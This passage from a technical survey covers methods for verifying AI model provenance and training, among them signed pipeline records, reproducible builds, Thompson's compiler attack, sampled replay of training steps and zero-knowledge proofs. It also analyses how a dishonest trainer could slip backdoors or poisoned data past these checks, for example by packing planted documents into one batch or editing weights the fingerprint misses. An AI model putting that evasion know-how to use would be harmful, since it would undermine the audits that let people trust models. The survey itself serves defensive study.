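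Spoczynski and colleagues tested their Atlas prototype, which uses Intel's TDX, on two fine-tuning jobs, one for BERT, an older language model, and one for a BGE reranker, which orders search results. Recording added less than 8% to training time, and caching cut verification time by up to half. These figures are preliminary, and the paper doesn't give the running times behind them. The researchers also note that GPU attestation was still hard to integrate, so the results may not carry over to the GPU clusters on which labs train large models. Atlas relies on Intel, the log operator and the verifier, and it does not cover physical attacks such as those that use an interposer.

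*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records a model's provenance without special hardware. The platform trains the model itself, and customers can upload only a dataset, a model and a list of settings. It runs a fixed program in an isolated container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto link and a bill of materials. Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231.

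Customers can't run their own code on the system, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, so F couldn't train its medical assistant there unless the operators first approved and added a suitable program. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the system a reference architecture and don't intend it for production.

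With AIBoMGen, H relies on the platform's operator, whose single key signs every bill of materials, instead of on F's word about the recipe. This helps if the operator is more trustworthy than F or has less reason to lie, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency might back such a service. The platform would still accept poisoned data in a valid format.

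*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a short position paper presented as a plan for fuller work, proposes a gate that every artifact must pass before it enters a company's training or production systems. Training claims cover data, code, settings and hardware, while release claims cover the artifact's digest, file format, accompanying code and scan results. The gate verifies signatures, scans the files and then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact.

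In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model until someone repackages it in a safe format or supplies provenance. A company that also has a sandbox can load the model there and block it if it tries to contact the network. Tan and colleagues plan to measure delay and false alarms, among other things, but report no results yet. They say that these checks can't reliably find a subtle backdoor, so for behaviour, the gate mostly shows H which artifacts lack evidence.

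### 392 million lines of other people's code

AIBoMGen's platform is a root of trust, and it contains Docker, TensorFlow, a message broker, a database, a file store and Trivy, the scanner that attackers compromised in March. Each has its own dependencies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures how far such dependencies extend. It lists the jobs that software does in an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers, and selects 48 open-source projects that together cover every job and are demonstrably used in production.

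The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and following the dependencies of those dependencies leads to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, so operators take on nearly four lines of package code for each line in the projects they chose. More than 60% of the projects' own code belongs to shared infrastructure, such as containers and monitoring, which every stage of the pipeline uses.

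The stack is a composite, so a given company may run only part of it, and much of the code in a package never executes. But the total also leaves out some code, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace indirect dependencies for C and C++ projects and their graph omits components such as GPU drivers. The total is best read as an order of magnitude, though even a tenth of it is far more than anyone could review.

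Cesarano and Monperrus also describe ways in which AI systems can break even when every signature is valid. In their *versioning* gap, parts must match but nothing enforces it. F trained its adapter against one exact version of L's base. If L releases an update and C installs it, both files have valid signatures, but F never tested the combination and its behaviour is undefined. Ordinary software has lockfiles, which fix the exact version of every dependency, and they want an equivalent that also covers adapters, prompts and search indexes. If L offers its model only as an online service, though, L can change the model and H can't keep a copy of the old one.

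The *observability* gap makes such mistakes hard to notice. Mismatched software tends to crash, whereas a mismatched model returns plausible answers of lower quality. Suppose the assistant gets worse over two weeks in which C updated the base, F changed the prompt and H tightened a filter. Monitoring speed and error rates would show nothing wrong. To find the cause, H would need every answer labelled with the versions that produced it, and Cesarano and Monperrus say that mainstream serving software doesn't add such labels.

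### Lineage with several parents

The *traceability* gap is the difficulty of listing everything an artifact was made from and everything made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset LAION-5B contained more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. Several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, had learned from its five billion captioned pictures. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could do this systematically, because no record connected the dataset to the models trained on it.

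The example pipeline gets complicated when people combine models. Suppose another fine-tuner, G, has also used L's base to make a translation model. F wants an assistant that speaks Spanish, so it *merges* its model with G's by adding its adapter to the base and averaging the result with G's weights. H then asks for a version small enough for tablets. F makes one by *distillation*, training a small model published by another lab, K, to imitate the larger model's answers.

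| Artifact | Made directly from |
|---|---|
| L's base | web text, V's preference data |
| F's adapter | L's base, dataset D |
| G's translation model | L's base, G's dataset |
| merged model | L's base, F's adapter, G's translation model |
| tablet model | merged model, F's practice prompts, K's small model |

This lineage is a graph rather than a chain. V's preference data reaches the merged model by three routes: through the base directly, through F's adapter and through G's model. If V finds that an intruder flipped some of its judgements, all five artifacts in the table are suspect, and replacing only the adapter would leave the other two routes open. Tracing a fault back from the tablet model leads to ten other artifacts, not counting whatever K used to make its model. The tablet model is also a different network from the merged one, with its own weights, so only a record from F, not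 a comparison of the files, would reveal that one had learned from the other.

Cesarano and Monperrus say that in-toto and SLSA can describe only steps with a single parent. That seems too strong for in-toto, where a link can list any number of input files. In Torres-Arias and colleagues' worked example, the packaging step takes one file from the build step and another from the tagged source. F could record its merge in the same way. The harder problem is that one owner decides which keys may sign for which steps in a layout, and no one has that authority over V, L, G and K together. The four would have to agree on what each records and who may see it.

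Companies may not want to disclose a model's provenance. Cesarano and Monperrus note that licences can forbid disclosing the data, training methods can be trade secrets, and companies worry that disclosure will widen their legal liability. L might also not want competitors to learn that it buys from V. Companies with the most to hide have the strongest reasons to stay silent, so a purely voluntary system is likely to have gaps where H most needs information.

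Commitments remove some of these obstacles. L can publish a digest that fixes its list of suppliers and datasets without revealing the list, and later open a single entry, for example to show a regulator whether a tainted batch is on it. That protects trade secrets but doesn't reduce L's liability risk, because L would still be creating evidence against itself. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that some disclosures will need contracts or regulation. H could start by requiring F to supply a signed list of base models and datasets as a condition of the purchase, but it has no contract with G or K.

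### Does signing only move the trust?

Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that in-toto and SLSA move the problem of verification without solving it. Instead of trusting the artifact, H now trusts whoever vouches for it. An attacker who controls F's training server can plant a backdoor and have the server sign a record of the run that shows nothing wrong.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, answers a related complaint, that signatures add nothing visible to a system that already uses digests. Nesbitt's reply is that these tools assume somebody has already broken in somewhere, and limit what the intruder can do. Three well-known attacks, run through in-toto, show how:

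- In 2024 a maintainer of xz, a compression tool, hid code that activated a backdoor in the release archive but not in the public source. A rule that the archive must match the source would have exposed it. Archives of this kind also contain generated files, so in practice the layout would have needed a step that regenerates them.
- The attackers who altered Codecov's upload script changed it in storage, after the build. A rule comparing the stored file with the build's output would have failed.
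- At SolarWinds the attackers controlled the build server, so they could have used its signing key too. Nesbitt's remedy is a threshold: two independent builders must produce the same file.

In each case, the public source, the build's output or a second build was available as a trustworthy comparison. The reply to the objection is therefore strong for tampering between steps. Before H checked F's provenance, anyone who could write to the model hub, a mirror or F's storage could have replaced the adapter. Afterwards none of them can do so unnoticed, and H's trust has moved to a smaller group, a short list of named signers.

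If the signer is dishonest or compromised, H mainly gains attribution. If F publishes through a log, it can't quietly give H a special version of the adapter, because H can check that it received the same version everybody else sees. If someone later finds a backdoor by other means, they can look up in the log which account signed the file and what else that account signed, so other customers can be warned. But the account may not lead to the culprit. For example, LiteLLM's October attacker acted through two engineers' identities.

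Thresholds would be the best defence against a compromised signer, but they fail for training, the step that matters most here. Two honest training runs give different weights, so a second trainer's result wouldn't match F's even if both had followed the recipe exactly. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that outsiders rebuild the deterministic steps, such as preprocessing, file conversion and quantization, and rely on attestation only for training. H would then have to take F's word only for the contents of D and the training run.

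## Checking training by running it again

If someone else could repeat F's training run and get the same adapter, H would no longer have to take F's word for the run. Programmers already check compiled software by building it a second time. Training is much harder to repeat exactly, and if the tools are sabotaged, a second run with the same tools can reproduce the sabotage, as Ken Thompson showed for compilers in 1984.

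### A compiler that reinserts its own flaw

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, a file of machine instructions that few people can. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to exploit this. Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, took three steps:

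1. Change the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the new executable.
3. Compile the altered source once, install the result as the official compiler, and restore the original source.

From then on, clean source compiles into a compromised compiler, and that compiler turns a clean login program into a compromised one. Reading every line of source code would not reveal the compromise. The trusted base for the login program therefore includes every compiler in the chain that produced it, including ones that nobody has run for years.

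*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts that a bug in Thompson's own version of the attack made the compiler grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it. Its users noticed, and tinkered until they broke the part that copied itself. Thompson wasn't sure that they ever realised what they had broken.

### Building the same file twice

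OpenSSF's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code can recreate the same files bit for bit. This usually also requires the build instructions and a description of the build environment. Ordinary builds of the same source differ for harmless reasons, such as the user IDs stored in an archive or the order in which parallel jobs finish.

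Projects can remove these differences with effort. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the developers of the Go programming language eliminated ten of them, and since August 2023 anyone who builds Go's tools gets identical files on any computer. Andrew Ayer has independently rebuilt more than 2,600 versions, all of which matched. In *Re*, an email about Debian's release rules, Gevers (2026) reported that since 9 May the project had blocked new packages that others can't reproduce, with some exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98% of builds had already been reproduced.

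Independent rebuilds would expose an attacker who controls one build server, as at SolarWinds, but not a compromised compiler like Thompson's. If every rebuilder uses that compiler, they all get the same compromised file and agree that it is correct. The compiler is a single point of failure, like the scanner that H's two evaluators shared.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed an answer from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose a user has a compiler executable, A, and its published source. The publisher says that an older compiler, P, built A, and the source of P is available too. The user finds an unrelated compiler, T, and proceeds as follows:

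1. Compile A's source with P and check that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the user has the right files and settings, but a compromised compiler passes this check as well.
2. Compile P's source with T. Call the result P′.
3. Compile A's source with P′. Call the result A′.
4. Compare A′ with A, bit for bit.

P′ will differ from P, because T generates different machine instructions from the compiler that built P. But both come from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce the same file when they compile A's source. If P carries Thompson's flaw, it will have passed the flaw to A. Unless T inserted the flaw too, P′ won't have it, and A′ will differ from A.

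The conclusion depends on T, the computer and the comparison program containing nothing that would alter this result. T must also interpret P's source as its programmers intended, and the compiler that P's source describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. T can be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect the test.

An attacker must now compromise both A and T, and the user can choose T after the attack has happened. Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one corrupted on purpose. More recently, the developers of GNU Mes, a compiler for building operating systems from scratch, got identical results from three Linux distributions with different versions of GCC. Wheeler points out that these systems are closely related, so the result adds only limited confidence.

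A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source. Wheeler's example is a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that was found in 2016 to add data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling wouldn't normally detect such behavior.

### Why two training runs differ

In training, the weights correspond to the executable, the dataset and recipe to the source code, and the training software, drivers and GPUs together to the compiler. But an auditor who retrained F's adapter on D using R would usually get different weights.

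Rerunning training can give a different result partly because computers round each floating-point sum, so the order of adding matters. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, gives 1.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which threads finish first, which can change how the result is rounded. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports this variation in matrix multiplication libraries, in the routines that combine results from several GPUs, and in the code for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate words to one another. A driver or library update can also substitute a different algorithm, which rounds differently even if it always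 runs in the same order. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences carry forward and can grow. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the digest of a trained model provides no evidence of whether the stated procedure produced it.

Wheeler's method doesn't carry over to training. It allows P and P′ to differ as files because it compares only what they produce. If an auditor trains F's adapter with different software, the original weights and the auditor's are themselves the final products, and no later step makes them identical.

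### What repeatable training costs

Engineers can make training deterministic by fixing the order of every sum. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did this for Llama 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They used a deterministic version of the attention code, fixed the choice of matrix algorithms, and used a communication mode that always adds numbers in the same order.

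| Length of training text (tokens) | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Attention accounts for nearly all the extra time. On a $100 million training run, the same percentages would come to between $1.6 million and $8.2 million.

Making training deterministic may slow larger runs more, because they often split each layer of the model among several GPUs. The GPUs must then combine their partial results at every layer, and the fastest way to do this for messages above 128 MB isn't deterministic. The deterministic alternatives had 64% to 89% less bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that even the better one could make each step take 6% to 10% longer, but elsewhere in the paper they expect a small effect, because the GPUs can communicate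 while they compute. They haven't tested this on a full run, and the faster replacement they propose doesn't exist yet.

This kind of determinism also holds only for a fixed set-up, so an auditor who wants to reproduce F's weights needs the same GPU model and software versions, perhaps years later.

### Replaying a sample of the steps

Even a perfectly repeatable run costs as much to repeat as it did the first time. An auditor can save most of that cost, because training consists of separate steps. If θ stands for the weights, *s* for the optimizer state (running averages that guide each update) and *d* for the batch of data, then step *i* computes

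(θᵢ₊₁, *s*ᵢ₊₁) = *f*(θᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ).

Anyone who has θᵢ, *s*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ can check this step without running the others, so an auditor can replay a random sample of steps.

The trainer has to commit to a record of every step before learning which steps the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could cheat on the rest. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor chooses a secret random number before training and publishes a commitment to it. This number determines which steps the auditor checks, and the auditor reveals it only after the trainer's records can no longer change.

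The trainer also has to be able to recover the earlier states. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, takes up 810 GB, so 100 steps need 81 TB. Saving every *N*th state is cheaper, but the trainer must then replay forward from the last saved state to reach a sampled step. If saving a state costs γ, running a step costs ε, and the auditor samples each step with probability *p*, the average extra cost per step is about

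γ/*N* + ε*p*(*N* − 1)/2,

besides the cost of replaying the sampled steps themselves. With γ at a tenth of ε and *p* = 0.01, saving every step adds 10% to the cost of training, while saving every fifth adds 4%.

In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves intermediate weights and a record of the batches. A verifier repeats some of the training intervals and accepts results that are close enough to the saved weights. This tolerance allows for honest rounding differences, but it also gives a dishonest trainer some room to cheat. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider the method impractical at scale because the trainer must repeatedly copy out large amounts of weight data.

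In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published a statistical test that looks for traces of the declared data and takes less compute than rerunning the training. A language model briefly fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so a verifier can check whether each saved copy of the model fits the batches that the trainer says came just before it in this way. Passing the test supports a claim that the trainer used certain data, but it is poor evidence that the trainer used nothing else, because the declared batches leave traces even when poisoned ones are added. When Liu and Sharma added undeclared data to a run, this test couldn't reliably detect it.

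Refereed re-execution uses competing trainers instead of sampling. Two or more of them run the whole job and publish a digest of the model's state after each step. If their final digests match, the referee accepts the result. If they don't, the referee compares digests at the halfway point to find which half contains the first disagreement, then keeps halving that interval until one step is left. For a run of 100,000 steps, this takes 17 comparisons. The referee then replays the disputed step and rejects any trainer that got it wrong.

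Comparing replicated training runs catches even a single false step, and it needs only one honest replica, not a majority. But the client pays for at least two full runs, and the replicas must be deterministic, since otherwise even honest trainers would disagree. If all the replicas use the same compromised training library, they'll produce the same wrong result, and there will be no dispute for the referee to check.

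### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, has the trainer's own computers do the replaying, immediately after the step in question. A recording program runs beside the training job and adds one record per step to a signed chain, which they call a witness:

1. Before the update, the program records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the data batch.
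2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and a number that is unique to the run. The result decides whether to replay the step, with a probability of 1% in the main tests.
4. If it replays the step, it runs the training code that the trainer declared at the start on the same inputs. It compares the weight fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with what the training job produced.
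5. It adds the digest of the previous record and signs the new one. It uses each signing key once and derives the next from it.

The trainer can't know in step 1 whether a replay will follow, because the decision depends on entries it has not yet made. It can't delete or reorder records later without breaking the chain. Replaying on the same machine moments later also avoids having to reproduce an old set-up.

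A verifier needs no GPUs to check the chain. It confirms that the signatures are valid, that each record starts where the last one ended, that the program replayed the steps it should have, and that the replays matched. It also checks that the released weights match the final weights in the chain. The verifier can read the chain from start to finish without storing it.

Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the fingerprint is a *sketch*, a much smaller set of numbers computed from the weights. For a row *w* of a weight matrix, with *n* entries, the program multiplies *w* by a fixed random matrix *Q* with *n* rows and only ℓ columns, then hashes the resulting ℓ numbers, *wQ*, into the record. A change δ to the row goes unnoticed only if δ*Q* = 0, and Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter at least ℓ + 1 entries. If a row has 1,000 entries and its sketch has 10 numbers,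 altering ten or fewer entries always changes the sketch.

The data hashes cover every run of consecutive tokens above a certain length, so anyone with a passage of text can check whether it was in the declared data. Changing a comma in a book hides only the passages that contain that comma, whereas it would hide the whole book from Meiklejohn and colleagues' check.

A trainer might also hide data inside the training code, so that the model could learn it without any undeclared batch. To limit this, the system extracts the compiled code for one training step, measures its size and records its hash.

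Liu and Sharma tested models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, which they trained on two H100 GPUs, each step took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures come from runs that split the work between GPUs, which let the system copy data while the GPUs communicated. Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times larger than the largest model they tested.

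### How many false steps a sample catches

Suppose that *k* of the recorded steps are false, and that the system replays each step independently with probability *p*. If a replay always exposes a false step, the cheat escapes only if no replay lands on one. The probability of that is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At *p* = 0.01 this gives:

| False steps | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
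| 250 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

An attacker with 250 false steps has the same 8% chance of escaping detection whether the run has a thousand steps or a million. Sampling is therefore good at catching a trainer who cheats throughout, for example by using a different dataset, but it will almost always miss one who falsifies a single step. To have a 90% chance of catching a single false step, the system would have to replay 90% of the run.

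Liu and Sharma's own theorem has the same form, but as the base of the power it replaces 1 − *p* with the chance of missing the kind of false step that is hardest to detect. That chance is never below 1 − *p*, so the table gives the best case. Undeclared training data normally belongs to this best case, because with the usual optimizers it changes the optimizer state, and a replay compares the whole state.

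The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee against an attacker who edits the weights directly and leaves the sketch and the optimizer state unchanged. A replay can then detect the edit only through the one weight it compares. If the edit touches 1,000 weights out of 100 million, the chance of catching it at any one step is 0.01 × 0.00001, or one in ten million. Over 250 such steps, the theorem guarantees only about a 0.0025% chance of catching the attacker.

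The case that the system withstands this attack depends on experiments. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model on chosen texts while keeping every update in directions that the sketch doesn't register. The sketch detected every attempt they plotted. In a separate test they made random changes to parts of the model, and those that the sketch missed had almost no effect on the model's output. These results are encouraging, though a determined attacker might find a better method.

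The data experiments have a different weakness, which is that they tested only attacks that touch many steps. Liu and Sharma added, removed or swapped training sequences uniformly over the run, so *k* was large, and their system detected these attacks with near-certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. An attacker would do better to concentrate the changes in a few steps. If 250 planted documents are spread over 250 separate steps, they escape detection with probability 0.08, but if they are packed into one large batch, that probability rises to 0.99. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Whether a backdoor learned in a single step would survive the rest of training is an open question that these experiments don't address.

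An attacker whose cheat fails might also start again and hope for a luckier sample. The protocol forbids this by giving each run its own number and treating an abandoned run as a failure. Under the simple bound, at a 1% replay rate, an attacker with 250 false steps would need about 12 attempts on average, and an attacker with one false step would nearly always succeed on the first. The bound therefore doesn't support Liu and Sharma's claim that an attacker would need about 100 complete training runs, and the protocol depends on enforcing the rule about abandoned runs.

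### What H would still have to trust

If F supplied a witness for its adapter, H would rely less on F's honesty and more on the program that wrote the witness. But F runs that program on its own machines, where it could read or alter ordinary software. Liu and Sharma's proofs avoid this problem by assuming a zero-knowledge system, which would prove mathematically that the program ran as stated. Their working version is faster and instead uses white-box cryptography, which scrambles the program to make it very hard for the computer's owner to extract its keys or change what it does.

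This obfuscated program measures the rest of the software and produces the keys that sign the chain, so a forger who defeated it could obtain valid signatures on steps that never happened. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or modify it. They gave the AI model Kimi K3 the software and told it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They don't present this as a professional security audit, and eight hours is far less time than a well-funded attacker could take.

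Part of the recording code also runs in the same Python process as F's training code. The system looks for signs that F's code has tampered with the recording code, but Liu and Sharma describe these defences as best-effort. Trivy similarly shared an environment with LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

The replay also uses the same GPUs, drivers and libraries as the original step, so a compromised driver could compute the same wrong update both times, and the two results would match. Similarly, a compromised compiler passes the first step of Wheeler's method, the rebuild with the original compiler. Replaying some steps on another manufacturer's hardware would be closer to using the diverse compiler, T, but different hardware rounds differently, so the auditor would have to accept approximate matches.

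A witness also starts from an initial set of weights, which Liu and Sharma assume the verifier has and can inspect for anything hidden. That is reasonable when training starts from random numbers. But F's training starts from L's base model, whose billions of weights nobody can inspect this way, so a backdoor in the base would pass into the assistant even if every step in F's witness were correct. H would need a second witness, from L, that goes back to random weights. That witness would commit L to the preference data it bought from V, but every replay would still match if someone at V had flipped the judgements before the sale.

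## Checking training with cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, H wouldn't have to rely on the program that writes Liu and Sharma's record. F would send H a short file along with the adapter. From the file, H could confirm that F had trained the adapter by recipe R on data F had committed to, without seeing the data or the weights. It wouldn't matter what software F's machines were running, because anyone trying to make a file that passes the check for a false claim has only a negligible chance of succeeding. Proving training this way still takes a very large amount of computing time.

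### How a proof covers a training step

For one step of F's training, the procedure is as follows:

1. F publishes commitments, which fix the base model's weights, the adapter and the batch of data without revealing them.
2. F writes the step as a long list of equations, called constraints, that all hold only if every calculation is right. They use whole numbers modulo a large prime, which computers can add and multiply without rounding.
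3. F proves that it has values that satisfy every constraint and match the commitments. These include all the intermediate results, which stay secret.
4. H checks the proof, which takes far less work than checking each constraint.

Some functions in a language model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as equations. For these, both sides use a public table of valid input-output pairs, and F proves that every pair it used is in the table.

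Most of the computation in a step is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets H check a sum without adding it up. Suppose F has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. If we label them *f*(0,0), *f*(0,1), *f*(1,0) and *f*(1,1), the formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y* gives all four values and also defines *f* for every other *x* and *y*.

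1. F sends *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*,0) + *f*(*x*,1) = 4 + 2*x*. H checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
2. H picks a random number, say 7, and computes *g*(7) = 18. F must now show that *f*(7,0) + *f*(7,1) = 18.
3. F sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(7,*y*) = 10 − 2*y*. H checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 10 + 8 = 18.
4. H picks another random number, say 3, and computes *h*(3) = 4. F opens its commitment at the single point *f*(7,3), and H checks that the value is 4.

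If F had claimed 11, it would have had to send a false *g*, because the true one adds up to 10. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so unless H happened to pick that point, F would be left with another false claim, which the last step would expose. Real systems choose from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so H is extremely unlikely to pick that point. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. F can also derive the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so that anyone can check the proof from a single file.

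*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to low-rank adaptation, a common way to train adapters like F's. For each training step, it proves that the model's output was calculated correctly, layer by layer. It then does the same for the gradients (which determine how to change the weights), taking the layers in reverse order, and then for the update to the adapter.

### What the proofs certify and what they cost

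Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, group existing systems by what they prove and list the costs that their developers reported. These are typical figures for large models:

| What the proof certifies | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A committed model gave this output for this input | 13 billion parameters | close to 15 minutes for one pass through the model |
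| A training step ran correctly on committed weights and data | 3 to 13 billion parameters, training only an adapter | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| A committed model gets a stated score on inputs the auditor chose | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

The hardware and text lengths differ, so the times are not directly comparable.

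Proofs of inference (running a trained model) would let H check the claim that C serves the weights F released. F would publish a commitment to its weights and C would attach a proof to each answer, so H would no longer have to trust a chip maker, as it does with a TEE. These proofs are quickly getting faster. The 15-minute figure comes from a 2024 system that handled fewer than three tokens a second. In 2026 the company Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, on a single GPU. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls real-time proofs for frontier models "increasingly plausible" in the coming years. It lists assurance of training as a direction for future research.

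Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Liao and colleagues' times are for a batch of one example, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues, who share an author (Wang) with that paper, ran the same system and found that proving a step for a 7-billion-parameter model took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it. Across the models they tested, checking a proof took 12 to 47 seconds, compared with the 2 to 4 seconds Liao and colleagues reported.

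Suppose F trains its adapter for 5,000 steps, each on one passage of 2,048 tokens. At the speeds Xia and colleagues measured, the training would take about two minutes, generating the proofs would take about two weeks, and H would need more than two days to check them. H could check the training far faster by repeating it, so the proofs are worth having only if F can't show H its data or weights, for example because D contains patient records.

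Proofs of training can be quick to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a system in which each proof also covers the one before it, so the final proof takes 103 milliseconds to check however many steps there were. But the system needed 22 minutes to prove each step for an image model with only 10 million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also combines the proofs of all the steps into one. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 17 to 31 seconds a step, with checks under 200 milliseconds, but the paper doesn't report the size of the model.

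Proving is slow partly because the numbers in a proof can be 256 bits wide, while the GPU trains with 16-bit ones. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one adapter step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and fits on one 80 GB card only because the system handles the layers one at a time.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by leaving the training out of the proof. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's error on medical questions, and an acceptable range. The trainer then commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks the test questions, so the trainer can't tune the weights to them. Finally, the trainer proves what the committed model scored. The proof takes the same amount of computation however long the training took.

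The 131 seconds covers the main operations on a 512-token input, so a complete proof would take somewhat longer. Checking takes less than half a second. H could use such a proof to confirm that F's model meets an agreed standard on H's own dosage questions. The proof wouldn't show which data F used, so a model trained on stolen records could pass. F also sees the questions, which stay hidden in Schnabl and colleagues' TEE-based audits, so H would need new ones for each version of the model.

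### A blueprint for pre-training

None of these systems could cover the training of a large base model like L's. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give two reasons. The usual approach proves every operation, and it proves a whole-number copy of the calculation because the sumcheck protocol needs exact arithmetic and the GPU rounds its results.

Their blueprint instead checks individual multiplications and additions as the GPU performed them, rounding included, at an estimated 90 constraints each. Checking all of them in one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. The blueprint checks a sample, which cuts this to 2.6 × 10¹³:

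1. Before training, L publishes one digest that fixes the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification states the architecture, the numerical precision, the random seeds and the order of the data.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. L runs a first training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, L publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. Devices owned by the auditor, called network taps, copy the traffic on the cables between L's machines and hash it.
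4. Once L can no longer change its records, the auditor selects steps and values at random. L reruns the calculation and proves that the values match its published hashes, the taps' record and the specification.

Without the taps, L could publish consistent hashes for calculations that never took place. The taps can't capture traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allow network cards that attest to their own software. These are easier to install but weaker against an attacker who can tamper with the cards' software or supply chain.

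The blueprint also keeps L's methods secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that ordinary proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, because the public checking program encodes it. The blueprint's checking program is also public, but it works for any model and takes the specification as a private input.

The auditor samples 4,605 entries from each matrix it checks. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If one entry in a million is wrong, the chance is 99.5%. According to the blueprint, its security against such small deviations rests on several overlapping defences rather than a theorem.

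Claims about the amount of computation are easier to check. The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and enforcement relies on what developers report. Under the blueprint, L would commit to a maximum, and each proof would update a running total. If L secretly trained on twice the declared data, half of its steps would use undeclared examples, and seven random checks would catch this with probability 1 − 2⁻⁷, or about 99%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

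Only one of the blueprint's main figures is a measurement:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.6% to 8.2% longer training, to make it repeatable | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| 2% to 10% total overhead for a 405-billion-parameter model | estimate that carries over the measured range and adds 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing |
| 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs to prove one full step | estimate from an assumed proving speed, which the blueprint says may be optimistic |
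| $326,000 for a whole run's proofs, 0.33% of a $100 million budget | estimate that uses the same proving speed |
| about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept | estimate that depends on progress with 13 open problems |

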